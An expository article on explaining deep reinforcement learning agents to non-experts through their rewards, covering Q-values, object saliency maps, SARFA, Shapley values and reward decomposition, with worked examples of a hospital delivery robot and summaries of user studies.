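# Explaining deep reinforcement learning to non-experts through its rewards

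## What is a deep reinforcement learning network, and what would make it transparent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. After each action, the system receives a number, called the reward, that scores what just happened. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The network is a very large formula whose settings, called weights, are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Such systems have outplayed people at Go, chess and Atari video games, according to Bekkemoen's *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (2023), a review of 189 studies.

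The people who build a deep reinforcement learning network write the reward and leave the rest to training, so nobody writes down why the network turns left rather than right. Explaining the network through its rewards is one way to fill that gap. People chose the reward themselves, often in terms a non-expert can follow (a delivery, a crash, a late arrival), and many trained networks predict how much reward each action will bring. A reward-based explanation shows those predictions, or the goals behind them, to the people who use the system, live alongside it or have to approve it.

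### Learning from reward, with numbers

A hypothetical robot carries medicine around a hospital. At each step it is in some state (its position and what its camera shows) and takes an action, such as turning left or right. Its makers have set a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step: +10 for a delivery, −20 for bumping into someone, and 0 for anything else. A delivery or a bump ends the trip. The robot's policy is how it chooses an action in each state, and training aims to find a policy that collects as much total reward as possible over the whole trip.

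Later rewards count for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the discounted return from that step onwards is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Bekkemoen gives several usual justifications, among them that people and animals prefer rewards sooner and that distant rewards are less certain.

Now put the robot at a junction, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The left turn leads through a busy corridor, where the second step brings a delivery four times out of five and a bump one time out of five. The right turn leads the long way round through empty passages and brings a certain delivery on the fourth step. The expected discounted returns are:

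- left: 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) = 3.6
- right: 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29

These are Q-values. A Q-value is the expected total discounted reward from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = E[R_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi]$, where $\pi$ is the policy. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value turns right.

Nobody hands the robot those probabilities, so training has to recover the Q-values from experience. One method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate a little after every step. It adds the reward just received to the discounted Q-value of the best next action, and moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that target:

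$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\text{reward} + \gamma\,Q_{\text{best next}})$$

Suppose the current estimate for turning right is 5. The robot turns right, receives a reward of 0, and arrives at a spot whose best action has an estimate of 8.1. Discounted by one step, 8.1 becomes 7.29, so the old estimate was 2.29 too low. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of that, to 5.229. Training repeats corrections like this a great many times.

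A table of Q-values would be enough for a dozen junctions, but a camera can produce far too many different images for any table, so a neural network takes the table's place. This network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), takes an image as input and outputs one Q-value per action. Training adjusts its weights to shrink the squared gap between the prediction and the corrected target. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a DQN built for Atari games, in which the last four screens pass through four layers of image filters and a further layer of 512 units before the network outputs Q-values.

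Reading the weights would not explain the network's choices. A reason is about something, such as the people in the corridor or the patient waiting upstairs, but a weight is a multiplier between two units inside the network. It has no label, and the same weight helps to score many different situations. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) call it intractable to explain each parameter and scale that up to the entire network, and they add that this leaves even experts unable to tell why the network picks a particular action. The opacity therefore has little to do with secrecy, since patients would understand the network no better if a hospital published every weight.

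Some networks output an action directly instead of choosing it by Q-value, as a DQN does. In the common "actor-critic" design, one part of the network acts and a separate part, the critic, predicts reward in order to train it. The critic's predictions shape the policy during training but do not pick the action at the moment of choice, so an explanation that cites them is less directly tied to the decision than it would be in a DQN.

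### The reward function, the prediction and the behaviour

People easily confuse the reward function that the makers wrote, the future reward that the network predicts, and the behaviour that everyone can see. The hospital robot's reward function stays at +10 and −20 whatever the traffic, but its predictions and behaviour can change. If the corridor gets quieter and a bump happens on only one trip in twenty, the Q-value for turning left rises to 0.9 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20) = 7.65, and a well-trained robot now goes left.

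The problem is worse if the robot was trained in an empty building. The network's training data then includes no collisions with people, so it predicts 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the left turn and sends the robot into the crowd. Someone who had read the reward function would have expected the robot to avoid the crowd, because collisions carry a heavy penalty.

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The reward is 1 for getting the coin and 0 otherwise. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places. The character tended to run past the coin to the end of the level. The network had learned to move right, which earned the same reward during training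 as moving to the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this result with the coin in the middle of the level, where the network did not pursue it. The paper also found a remedy, which was to place the coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. A network trained this way, with the same reward function, went on to collect coins wherever they were.

It is less clear how little the coin influenced the badly trained network. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that shares the game's name, reports that a standard network got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline, and suggests that better dodging of monsters and lava could explain the difference. Di Langosco and colleagues found that the coin had slightly more influence, since their network missed it less often than a player who ignored it completely would have. Either way, the published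 rule "1 for the coin" is a poor guide to what the character does.

Publishing the reward function is still useful because it shows what the makers were training the network to do. But the network's behaviour depends on what it actually learned from that training. Bekkemoen adds that the return may leave out negative effects that matter once the system is in use, because they are hard or impossible to write as a formula. For example, a robot could do exactly what its reward function rewards and still frighten the patients.

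### Transparency, explanation and faithfulness

The literature has no agreed definition of transparency. Iyer and colleagues take theirs from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report concerned largely with military robots. It defines transparency as a descriptive quality of an interface, its ability to let an operator understand the "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process" of an intelligent agent, meaning a system that acts. Iyer and colleagues make only small changes, dropping the word "descriptive" and adding that the interface may be visual or linguistic.

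If transparency belongs to the interface, a network with the same weights can be transparent through one interface and opaque through another. Transparency also doesn't require the interface to show everything. Iyer and colleagues want information to be as succinct as possible, and Chen and colleagues warn that each addition gives the operator more to process.

Chen and colleagues divide the information an interface can give into three levels: the agent's current goals and actions, the reasoning behind them, and projected outcomes with their uncertainty. Predicted reward fits most naturally with the projected outcomes. In a DQN, it arguably also belongs at the reasoning level, because the network chooses an action by comparing predicted rewards.

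Their definition does not explicitly require explanations to be true, so a display of invented reasons could still leave an operator with a strong sense of understanding. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that addresses this by counting information towards transparency only if it is honest and relevant to the causes of what the system did. The information must also be in a form that is meaningful to the person receiving it, which usefully corrects a definition written with trained operators in mind.

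An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why the system acts as it does, and it is narrower than transparency. Showing a nurse the numbers 3.6 and 7.29 explains one turn to the right, but not how often the robot fails or what it will do in the lift. The interface could therefore give her that explanation many times a day and still be far from transparent.

A local explanation covers a specific case, such as why a robot turned right just now, while a global explanation covers general behaviour, such as when the robot avoids the corridor. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025), a checklist for judging how explainable a system is, draws on interviews in which stakeholders needed both kinds and found edge cases particularly helpful for seeing a system's limits. People seem to want the two kinds combined, so global explanations that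 refer to particular cases would serve them well.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what determines the network's behaviour. Researchers also call it fidelity, and Bekkemoen finds no clear distinction between the terms. One common way to measure it is to fit a simpler model to the network and count how often the two give the same output. This test is rather weak because two systems can produce the same action for different reasons.

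Winikoff and colleagues set a stricter standard. They argue that an explanation has to match the system's real reasoning, because one that doesn't can mislead people and so be worse than none. They consider it most reliable to generate explanations from the module that makes the decisions, or from a log of what it did. If a separate model produces the explanations, they recommend using hypothetical cases to check whether changing the supposed reason also changes the behaviour. For example, if the explanation is that a robot turned right because there were people in the corridor, the check is whether it would still turn right without them.

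A plausible explanation does not by itself make a network transparent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) discusses systems that learn to explain actions from examples of people's explanations. The resulting sentences can sound right without reflecting how the network decided, and Milani and colleagues caution that they may increase trust without justification.

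A mental model is a person's own understanding of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Winfield and colleagues describe a care robot whose owner asks what it would do if she fell down or forgot her medicine. Its answers help her build a mental model of the robot. A faithful explanation can still lead to a wrong mental model. For example, a nurse who sees that 7.29 is higher than 3.6 may conclude that the robot always avoids the corridor. Both numbers are correct, but the robot doesn't avoid the corridor on a quiet day.

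### Who is asking

What makes a network transparent depends on who wants to understand it, and published lists of stakeholders differ. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) uses four groups (developers, users, deployers and affected parties) and notes that they correspond to the definitions in the EU's AI Act. Winfield and colleagues use five: users, the wider public, and three expert groups (safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses).

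The most consequential disagreement is over people on the receiving end. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) counts them among the users. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which works through the case of a bank's loan-assessment system, treats "decision-subjects" as a role of their own, apart from the bank employees who operate the system or act on its output. For a machine that moves among people the separate role seems right. A patient in the corridor never asked for the robot and can't switch it off. Five roles are enough for the hospital:

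| Role | In the hospital | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| User | Nurse waiting for the medicine | Why did it go the long way instead of through the corridor? |
| Affected person | Patient with a walking frame | What will it do if I stop in front of it? |
| Operator | Dispatcher who can override it | Is this choice sound, or should I take over? |
| Reviewer | Safety certifier, ethics committee or accident investigator | What did its makers train it to value, and where does it fail? |
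| Developer | Engineer | What in the reward or the training produced this mistake? |

Bekkemoen lists six types of question that explanations answer: how, what, why, why not, what if, and how to get the system to do something else. The two Q-values at the junction largely answer the nurse's "why" and "why not" questions. They are nearly useless to the committee, which needs an explanation that covers many situations, and they help the patient only if someone can compute them for a situation that hasn't happened yet.

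The roles are also less fixed than they look in a table. In the interviews that Winikoff and colleagues cite, people took up the viewpoints of other roles at different times. A nurse who has just seen a near miss will start asking the questions an investigator would ask.

### Where reward fits among the alternatives

A minority of methods for explaining reinforcement learning use rewards. Saulières (2026), in another survey titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorted them by what they explain. Of these, 176 explain a policy as a whole, 90 a single action, and only 13 a sequence of actions.

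The largest policy-level group, with 88 works, aims to produce a policy that people can read, either by training one in a readable form from the start or by fitting a readable stand-in, such as a decision tree, to an opaque network. Milani and colleagues point out that anyone reading a stand-in is reading an approximation of the original policy.

Among the works on single actions, 54 identify the features of the current state that mattered, most often with a heat map over an image. Another 31 describe what the action is expected to lead to. Of these, 16 describe future states and 10 describe rewards. Eight of those ten use reward decomposition, which splits the reward into named parts, such as safety and speed, to show a choice as a trade-off between them.

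Reward makes up about a ninth of the work on explaining single actions. That share somewhat understates its role, because methods under other headings also use predicted reward. Some of the heat maps measure how much an object matters by the change in Q-value when the object disappears. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that shows people short clips of a system's behaviour, selects moments by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value (3.69 at the hospital junction). Of the six methods that compare what a system did with what it might have done, five compare the rewards. Another 14 works are attempts to make the reward function itself readable. Qing and colleagues divide much the same field into four main branches: reward, the agent's model, the state and the task.

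Bekkemoen gives the best argument for focusing this much on reward. Many explanation methods were developed for systems that label one image at a time, where only the immediate input needs explaining. But a reinforcement learning system chooses actions based on what is likely to follow. A heat map might highlight the people in the corridor, which would show the nurse that they affected the robot's choice, but not that the robot had a slower route with a better expected outcome.

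Researchers would have to test with people whether knowing this would help her understand the robot better, and they have been slow to run such tests. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 include a user study. Milani and colleagues write only that reward-based explanations "may help laypeople".

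## Can a picture show which objects the network expects reward from?

A saliency map can explain a move in a video game by marking the parts of the screen that the move's Q-value depends on. The simplest kind marks individual pixels. Iyer and colleagues proposed marking whole objects instead and tested the resulting maps on people.

### From pixels to objects

A pixel saliency map measures how sensitive the Q-value is to each pixel. Imagine brightening one pixel very slightly and running the network again. The more the Q-value for the chosen move shifts, the more that pixel matters. Calculus gives the answer for every pixel at once. Close to the current screen $s_0$, the Q-value is roughly a straight-line function of the pixels, $Q(s,a) \approx w^T s + b$, and the map displays the slopes:

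$$w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

Iyer and colleagues show such a map for a network playing Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which a character eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. As the character moves right, the map highlights a vague region of the maze. A viewer can tell roughly where the important pixels are, but not whether they matter because of a ghost or a pellet. Part of the problem is that the slope measures the effect of making one pixel slightly brighter, while people want to know what would happen without the ghost.

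An object saliency map answers the question about the ghost, in four steps:

1. A program finds the objects by template matching. It slides a small picture of a ghost, for example, across the screen and records where the two match closely. Someone has to supply a picture of each kind of object beforehand.
2. The program hides one object by painting over it in the background colour.
3. The network computes the Q-value of the chosen action for the original screen $s$ and for the altered screen $s_o$. The difference is the object's score, $w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$.
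4. The program repeats this for every object and shades each one according to its $w$.

An object adds to the reward the network predicts if its $w$ is positive and reduces it if its $w$ is negative. Suppose the character is at a junction and the Q-value for moving right is 3. Hiding a pellet in the right-hand passage lowers the Q-value to 1, so the pellet's $w$ is 3 − 1 = +2. Hiding a ghost close behind the character raises the Q-value from 3 to 5, so the ghost's $w$ is 3 − 5 = −2.

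Neither number has to appear in the reward function. A ghost can have a negative $w$ even if the game deducts no points for getting caught, because a caught character has less chance to collect pellets afterwards.

Iyer and colleagues gave the networks in these experiments the detected objects as additional input layers, one per type of object, and report that networks with these layers played better than those without. The masking itself would work on any network that takes an image.

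### What 40 people made of the maps

Iyer and colleagues recruited 40 participants at the University of Pittsburgh for two tasks. In the first, participants twice watched a five-second clip that ended just after an important move. They then saw three frames of an object saliency map and judged whether it came from that clip. Half of the 20 maps did, and the others came from clips in which the character was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants could not judge by location alone.

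Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. Their pooled judgement was better. Ranking the trials by how many people answered "match" separated the true pairs from the false ones with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can evidently connect these maps to what happened in the game, though that falls short of understanding the network.

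The second task came closer to testing understanding. The clip stopped just before an important move. Half the participants then saw three ordinary screenshots, the other half saw the corresponding saliency maps, and everyone predicted the next move. Over ten scenarios, the map group got 58.0% right and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

Iyer and colleagues take the tie as a sign that both kinds of picture are valuable. The map group could not see the walls or easily tell what each object was, so matching the screenshot group was arguably an achievement. But the groups would also tie if neither picture added anything to the clip everyone had just watched. No group made predictions from the clip alone, so the study can't rule this out. It also didn't test the maps and screenshots together, which is probably how people would see them in a real interface.

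The results behind this average also differed widely between scenarios. In one of them, the character was heading down and could either turn left towards a cherry or carry on towards some pellets. It carried on down. Of the people with screenshots, 75% wrongly predicted the left turn, and almost all of their explanations mentioned the cherry. Of the people with maps, 60% correctly predicted that the character would keep going down, and they cited the pellets, which stood out in the shading.

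This is the most persuasive case for object saliency maps. The screenshot group reasoned as a human player would, but the network's priorities were different. However, the map group did significantly better in only two of the ten scenarios, and the screenshot group did significantly better in one. Iyer and colleagues suggest using the maps where human intuition fails, but a user who could recognise those moments in advance would have little need for a map.

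### Screens the network has never seen

The subtraction only makes sense if the network's output for the altered screen is meaningful. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object that masking changes the picture in a way the game would not, and that the network's response to such a picture may not be well defined. How serious this is depends on the object. Pellets disappear all the time in Ms. Pac-Man, so a screen with one fewer is fairly ordinary. But a Pong screen without a paddle never occurs in the game, so the network was never trained to give it a sensible Q-value.

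*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) provides some evidence that this matters. They tested five masking methods on DQNs for four Atari games. Their main test starts with a fully masked screen and uncovers the pixels from most to least important according to the saliency map. If the map is right, the Q-value should rise quickly, which gives a high score.

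A map can score much better or worse than random depending on what the test uses as an empty screen. For Pac-Man, maps made by covering small squares in black scored 3.08 when the test also began with a black screen, while randomly generated maps scored 0.53. When the test began with random noise instead, the black-square maps scored 0.54 and the random ones 0.85. Maps made with grey squares showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.32 from black and 2.98 from noise. Some networks even gave the fully masked screen a higher value than the real one.

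These maps show the effect of covering squares of the screen rather than objects. Painting over a ghost in the game's background colour is less arbitrary than covering it in grey, but the Q-value for the altered screen can still be wrong, and the viewer couldn't tell from the map.

### Stories that viewers bring to the map

A second objection is that people often interpret these pictures without testing their interpretations. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about networks' behaviour that were based on saliency maps, from a pool of 90 papers. All 46 equated the highlighted areas with what the network was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that a network had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

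Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories. They used rebuilt Atari games in which they could change the game rather than the picture, and drew new maps after each change.

The first story came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Maps light up around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the network has learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting on the tunnel faded for shifts in one direction and grew stronger for shifts in the other. If the network had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the tunnel's position should have made little difference.

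In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The network may have been using the score to keep track of its route. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. Every alteration changed how much reward the network collected, typically because the character died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before. The saliency map therefore looked much the same whether the network played well or badly.

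The third story was that Amidar's enemies became more salient as they came closer. The researchers found no consistent relationship over 1,000 frames, although it looked that way to the eye. The correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.298 to 0.119. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were all close to zero.

These were actor-critic networks, so the results may not apply to a DQN. Still, in the enemy example, experienced researchers saw a pattern that wasn't in the data, and the same could happen to anyone who reads maps by eye. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses separately.

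Non-experts face the same problem with less information. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) ran a study with 133 people recruited online. They trained three Pac-Man networks, each with a different reward function: the ordinary game score, a reward only for eating power pills (which make the ghosts edible), and the ordinary score with a penalty of 100 for being caught.

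Participants watched short clips of each network. Some saw randomly selected moments, and others saw moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids near-duplicates. Half of each group also saw a green heat map over the video, made by tracing the Q-value back through the network's layers to the pixels. The map showed only evidence in favour of the action, so unlike an object saliency map, it couldn't mark a ghost as bad.

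| Measure | Random clips | With heat map | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | With heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking the objects that mattered most | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices of the better of two networks | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Adding the heat map made less difference than choosing better clips. The map did not significantly improve either measure, although the rise from 54% to 65% was close to significant (p = 0.062). Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips also described the networks' strategies somewhat better with the map, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.088).

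In the pilot studies, some people thought a network was good because its highlighting was spread across the screen, which they took as a sign that it was considering more information. The network had not yet learned which information was important. This misreading is particularly worrying because the map made a poorly trained network look more competent to these viewers.

### Which objects matter to this move?

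The formula for $w$ also has the problem that it mixes up how good the situation is with how good this particular move is. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position where White's bishop move traps Black's queen and rook. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it from the board substantially lowers the value of every move, including the bishop move, so the formula marks White's queen as important.

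Their alternative is SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, where $\hat{a}$ is the chosen action:

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

It then measures how much the chosen action's share falls when an object disappears, $\Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$, where $s'$ is the altered state. If an object raises or lowers all the Q-values equally, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity.

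The other property, relevance, concerns the actions that the network did not choose. SARFA calculates shares among those actions alone and measures how much they change when the object disappears, using a standard measure of difference called the KL divergence, $D_{KL}$. It converts this into $K = 1/(1 + D_{KL})$, which is 1 if nothing changes and falls towards 0 as the change grows. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

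$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

In the Ms. Pac-Man example, suppose moving up and moving left both have a Q-value of 2, and a second ghost is waiting in the left-hand passage:

| Hidden object | Q(right) | Q(up) | Q(left) | $w$ for moving right | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Pellet on the right | 1 | 2 | 2 | +2 | 0.59 |
| Ghost close behind | 5 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
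| Ghost on the left | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |

$w$ is large for the ghost behind the character, even though the character would move right with or without it, and zero for the ghost on the left, even though the character would go left if that ghost weren't there. SARFA scores both ghosts correctly as explanations of the choice. It slightly lowers the left ghost's score, from 0.63 to 0.55, because hiding that ghost also changes the balance between up and left. This reduction seems wrong for someone asking why the character didn't go left, since that ghost is the reason.

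SARFA's score doesn't measure an amount of reward or label an object as good or bad, so $w$ still shows more directly which objects the network expects reward from.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA with 40 skilled amateur chess players, who each saw 15 puzzles. The players solved 56.67% of puzzles without a map and 72.41% with a SARFA map. With maps based on the formula of Iyer and colleagues, they solved only 24.60% and took longer. The paper describes those maps as marginally better than no map, although the solve rate it reports for them is much lower.

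The result is less relevant to non-experts than it looks. The maps explained moves by Stockfish, a chess program that searched ahead and scored positions with hand-made rules. It was not a deep reinforcement learning network. The maps also highlighted the pieces behind the program's chosen move, so a good map worked as a hint, and people can use a hint to solve a puzzle without understanding the program that supplied it.

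*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides a little evidence that SARFA links objects to the right actions. It compares several methods on an example from a food-collecting game. SARFA and one other method linked each piece of food to a move that could reach it, while three others linked some food to moves that could not.

### Sharing credit between objects

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that hiding features one at a time ignores how they interact. If two ghosts block the same passage, hiding either one leaves it blocked, so both score zero.

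Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by considering every combination of features. Suppose the network's predicted reward is 5 when neither ghost's position is known, and 2 once either or both are known. Revealing the first ghost's position lowers the prediction by 3, and revealing the second doesn't change it. Averaging over both orders gives each ghost a Shapley value of −1.5.

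In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) apply this idea to a network's actions, actual return and predicted return. To hide a feature, they average over the states that the policy visits and that match the features still known, rather than painting the feature out. In principle, this avoids the impossible screens that masking creates.

The drawback is the amount of computation, since each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Beechey and Şimşek therefore train further neural networks to estimate the values. The estimates were close to the exact values in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with only 53 states. In far larger versions, the training converged reliably, but nobody could compute the exact values to check the estimates. They have not yet tested the method on people, and they describe user studies as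 essential.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond more directly to the complaint about storytelling. They add up the saliency of each object over many screens and check the totals against behaviour. In one experiment, they added a second ball to Pong and varied its reward. The first ball had more saliency when it alone brought reward, but saliency shifted to the second when bouncing that one also brought reward. In separate trials where a network could play only one of the balls, it usually played the one with more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the colours.

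However, networks trained with a worthless second ball still gave it some weight and sometimes played it. High saliency therefore does not prove that an object brings reward, or even that the makers meant the network to respond to it. For a reviewer, the most useful information in the picture may be that an object is salient when it was not meant to be.

Even an accurate object map gives each object only one number. A ghost with a score of −2 would be shaded the same whether the score reflected a likely capture, a long detour or a missed cherry. Huber and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people did benefit when a saliency map came with a breakdown of the predicted reward into its parts.

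## How does splitting the reward into parts explain a choice?

By splitting the reward into named parts, reward decomposition shows what the network expects an action to gain and what it expects the action to cost. The hospital robot's reward already has two parts, one for deliveries and one for bumps, so each Q-value at the junction splits in two:

| Turn | Delivery | Bump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
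| Left | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 | −0.9 × 0.2 × 20 = −3.6 | 3.6 |
| Right | 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 | 0 | 7.29 |

A nurse can't tell from the totals alone whether the robot took the long way to make the delivery more certain or to avoid hitting someone. The parts show that it was mainly to avoid hitting someone. Bumps account for 3.6 of the 3.69 points between the two turns. The delivery column is almost the same for both, because the long route is certain but slow.

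Researchers call a bar chart of these numbers "reward bars." *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports a test of reward bars on non-experts.

### One prediction for each part

Let $C$ be the set of reward components and $R_c(s,a)$ the reward of type $c$. The total reward is the sum of the components, and the Q-values add up in the same way:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a) \qquad\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

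The Q-values add up because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and discounting shrinks every component by the same factor. This only works if every component is calculated for the same policy $\pi$. The −3.6 for turning left is the expected penalty if the robot turns left and then continues as usual. A robot trained only to avoid bumps might stop in the corridor, and its expected penalty would be different.

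A decomposed DQN has one output for each combination of action and component, so a network with four actions and eight components has 32 outputs. The components can share the network's early layers and have separate final layers, called heads. To choose an action, the agent adds up each action's outputs across the heads and takes the action with the highest total.

Reward bars have an advantage over most explanations because they show the numbers that the network added up to make the choice, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. Those numbers may still be poor predictions, depending on how the heads learned them.

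### From faster learning to explanation

People used reward decomposition to train systems long before they used it to explain them. In 2003, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed building a complex system from simpler learners, each with its own reward. A central controller would add up the learners' Q-values for each action and pick the action with the highest total.

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) split the reward to make learning easier. They gave every pellet, fruit and ghost in Ms. Pac-Man its own reward function, because the value of one pellet depends mostly on where the character is, while the value of the whole screen depends on over 150 objects at once. Their system scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier system.

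It did this with close to 1,800 separate value functions, too many to read in a bar chart. The components that make a task easy to learn are not necessarily ones a person would want to read about.

Explanation became the purpose of splitting the reward in 2018, when *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, by Erwig, Fern and colleagues, applied the idea to programs in which the programmer leaves a decision open when unsure how to code it, and reinforcement learning learns how to make it. The programmer also labels each reward with a type. This takes little extra work, because anyone who writes a reward function has already thought about the different ways of earning reward.

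A year later, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues asked in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* whether the components were correct. An explanation needs correct components because people read them, whereas a system built only for a high score can work with wrong ones if their total still leads it to good actions.

### Which next action does each part assume?

Each head learns by the same kind of correction as ordinary Q-learning, but its target counts only the reward of its own type:

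$$\text{target}_c = r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action in that state. The learning rules differ only in which action they use for $a'$, and this determines what the bars mean.

- **HRA**, the hybrid reward architecture in its basic form, uses the action that is best for that component alone.
- **drSARSA** uses the action that the system actually took next in training, including the random actions it takes in order to explore. Erwig and colleagues used a rule of this kind, which they took from Russell and Zimdars.
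- **drQ**, short for decomposed reward Q-learning, uses the action with the highest total over all components.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show what goes wrong with HRA in a small example with two goals, which is easy to move to the hospital. Suppose the robot has medicine for ward A, worth 10, and for ward B, worth 8. Each ward is one step away, and either delivery ends the trip. The robot can also wait where it is. Going to A is worth 10 and going to B is worth 8 under every rule, but the rules disagree about waiting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and a robot that explores by picking one of its three options at random on 30% of training steps, the values come out like this:

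| Rule | Waiting: ward A part | Waiting: ward B part | Waiting: total | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 | Waits |
| drSARSA | 7.9 | 0.8 | 8.7 | Goes to A |
| drQ | 9 | 0 | 9 | Goes to A |

Under HRA, the head for each ward values every action as if the robot will go to that ward next. The robot can't go to both wards next, but the sum counts both deliveries, so waiting gets a higher value than going anywhere. The comparison is the same at every step, so the robot waits forever.

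Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor, and they found attractors in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. A system trained this way with $\gamma = 0.9$ went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.4 fixed this but made distant fruit nearly worthless.

drSARSA makes a smaller mistake. The robot goes to the correct ward, but the bars for waiting include 0.8 for ward B, where the trained robot would never go. That 0.8 comes entirely from random moves in training. Exploring less would shrink it, but Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the robot doesn't choose, and the network learns those values by exploring.

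For Ms. Pac-Man, Van Seijen and colleagues instead assumed that the character moves at random from then on. Values learned this way add up correctly, but they would make strange explanations because they describe the future of a character that wanders at random. In the experiments, the ghosts' values outweighed all the others when only a few pellets remained, so the researchers had to rescale the other values before adding them.

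Only drQ gives the component values of the policy that the robot will actually follow. It is easiest to see why by adding up its targets. Every head uses the same next action, the one with the highest total, so the sum over components is

$$\sum_c r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

which is exactly the target of ordinary Q-learning. The total therefore converges to the optimal Q-value for the usual reasons. HRA's targets add up to $\sum_c r_c + \gamma \sum_c \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$ instead. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, and it is larger whenever the components favour different actions. That is the overestimate which keeps the robot waiting.

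A correct total doesn't guarantee correct components, however. Early in training, the action with the highest total keeps changing, so each head is chasing a moving target, and the standard convergence proof does not cover it. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that after a finite number of updates the process behaves well, and that each head then closes in on its correct value. Their theorem states that if drQ runs under the standard conditions for Q-learning, then for every component, state and action,

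$$Q_c^{t}(s,a) \to Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a) \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where $t$ counts the updates and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. The standard conditions are that training updates every state-action pair infinitely often, and that the learning rates shrink neither too fast nor too slowly.

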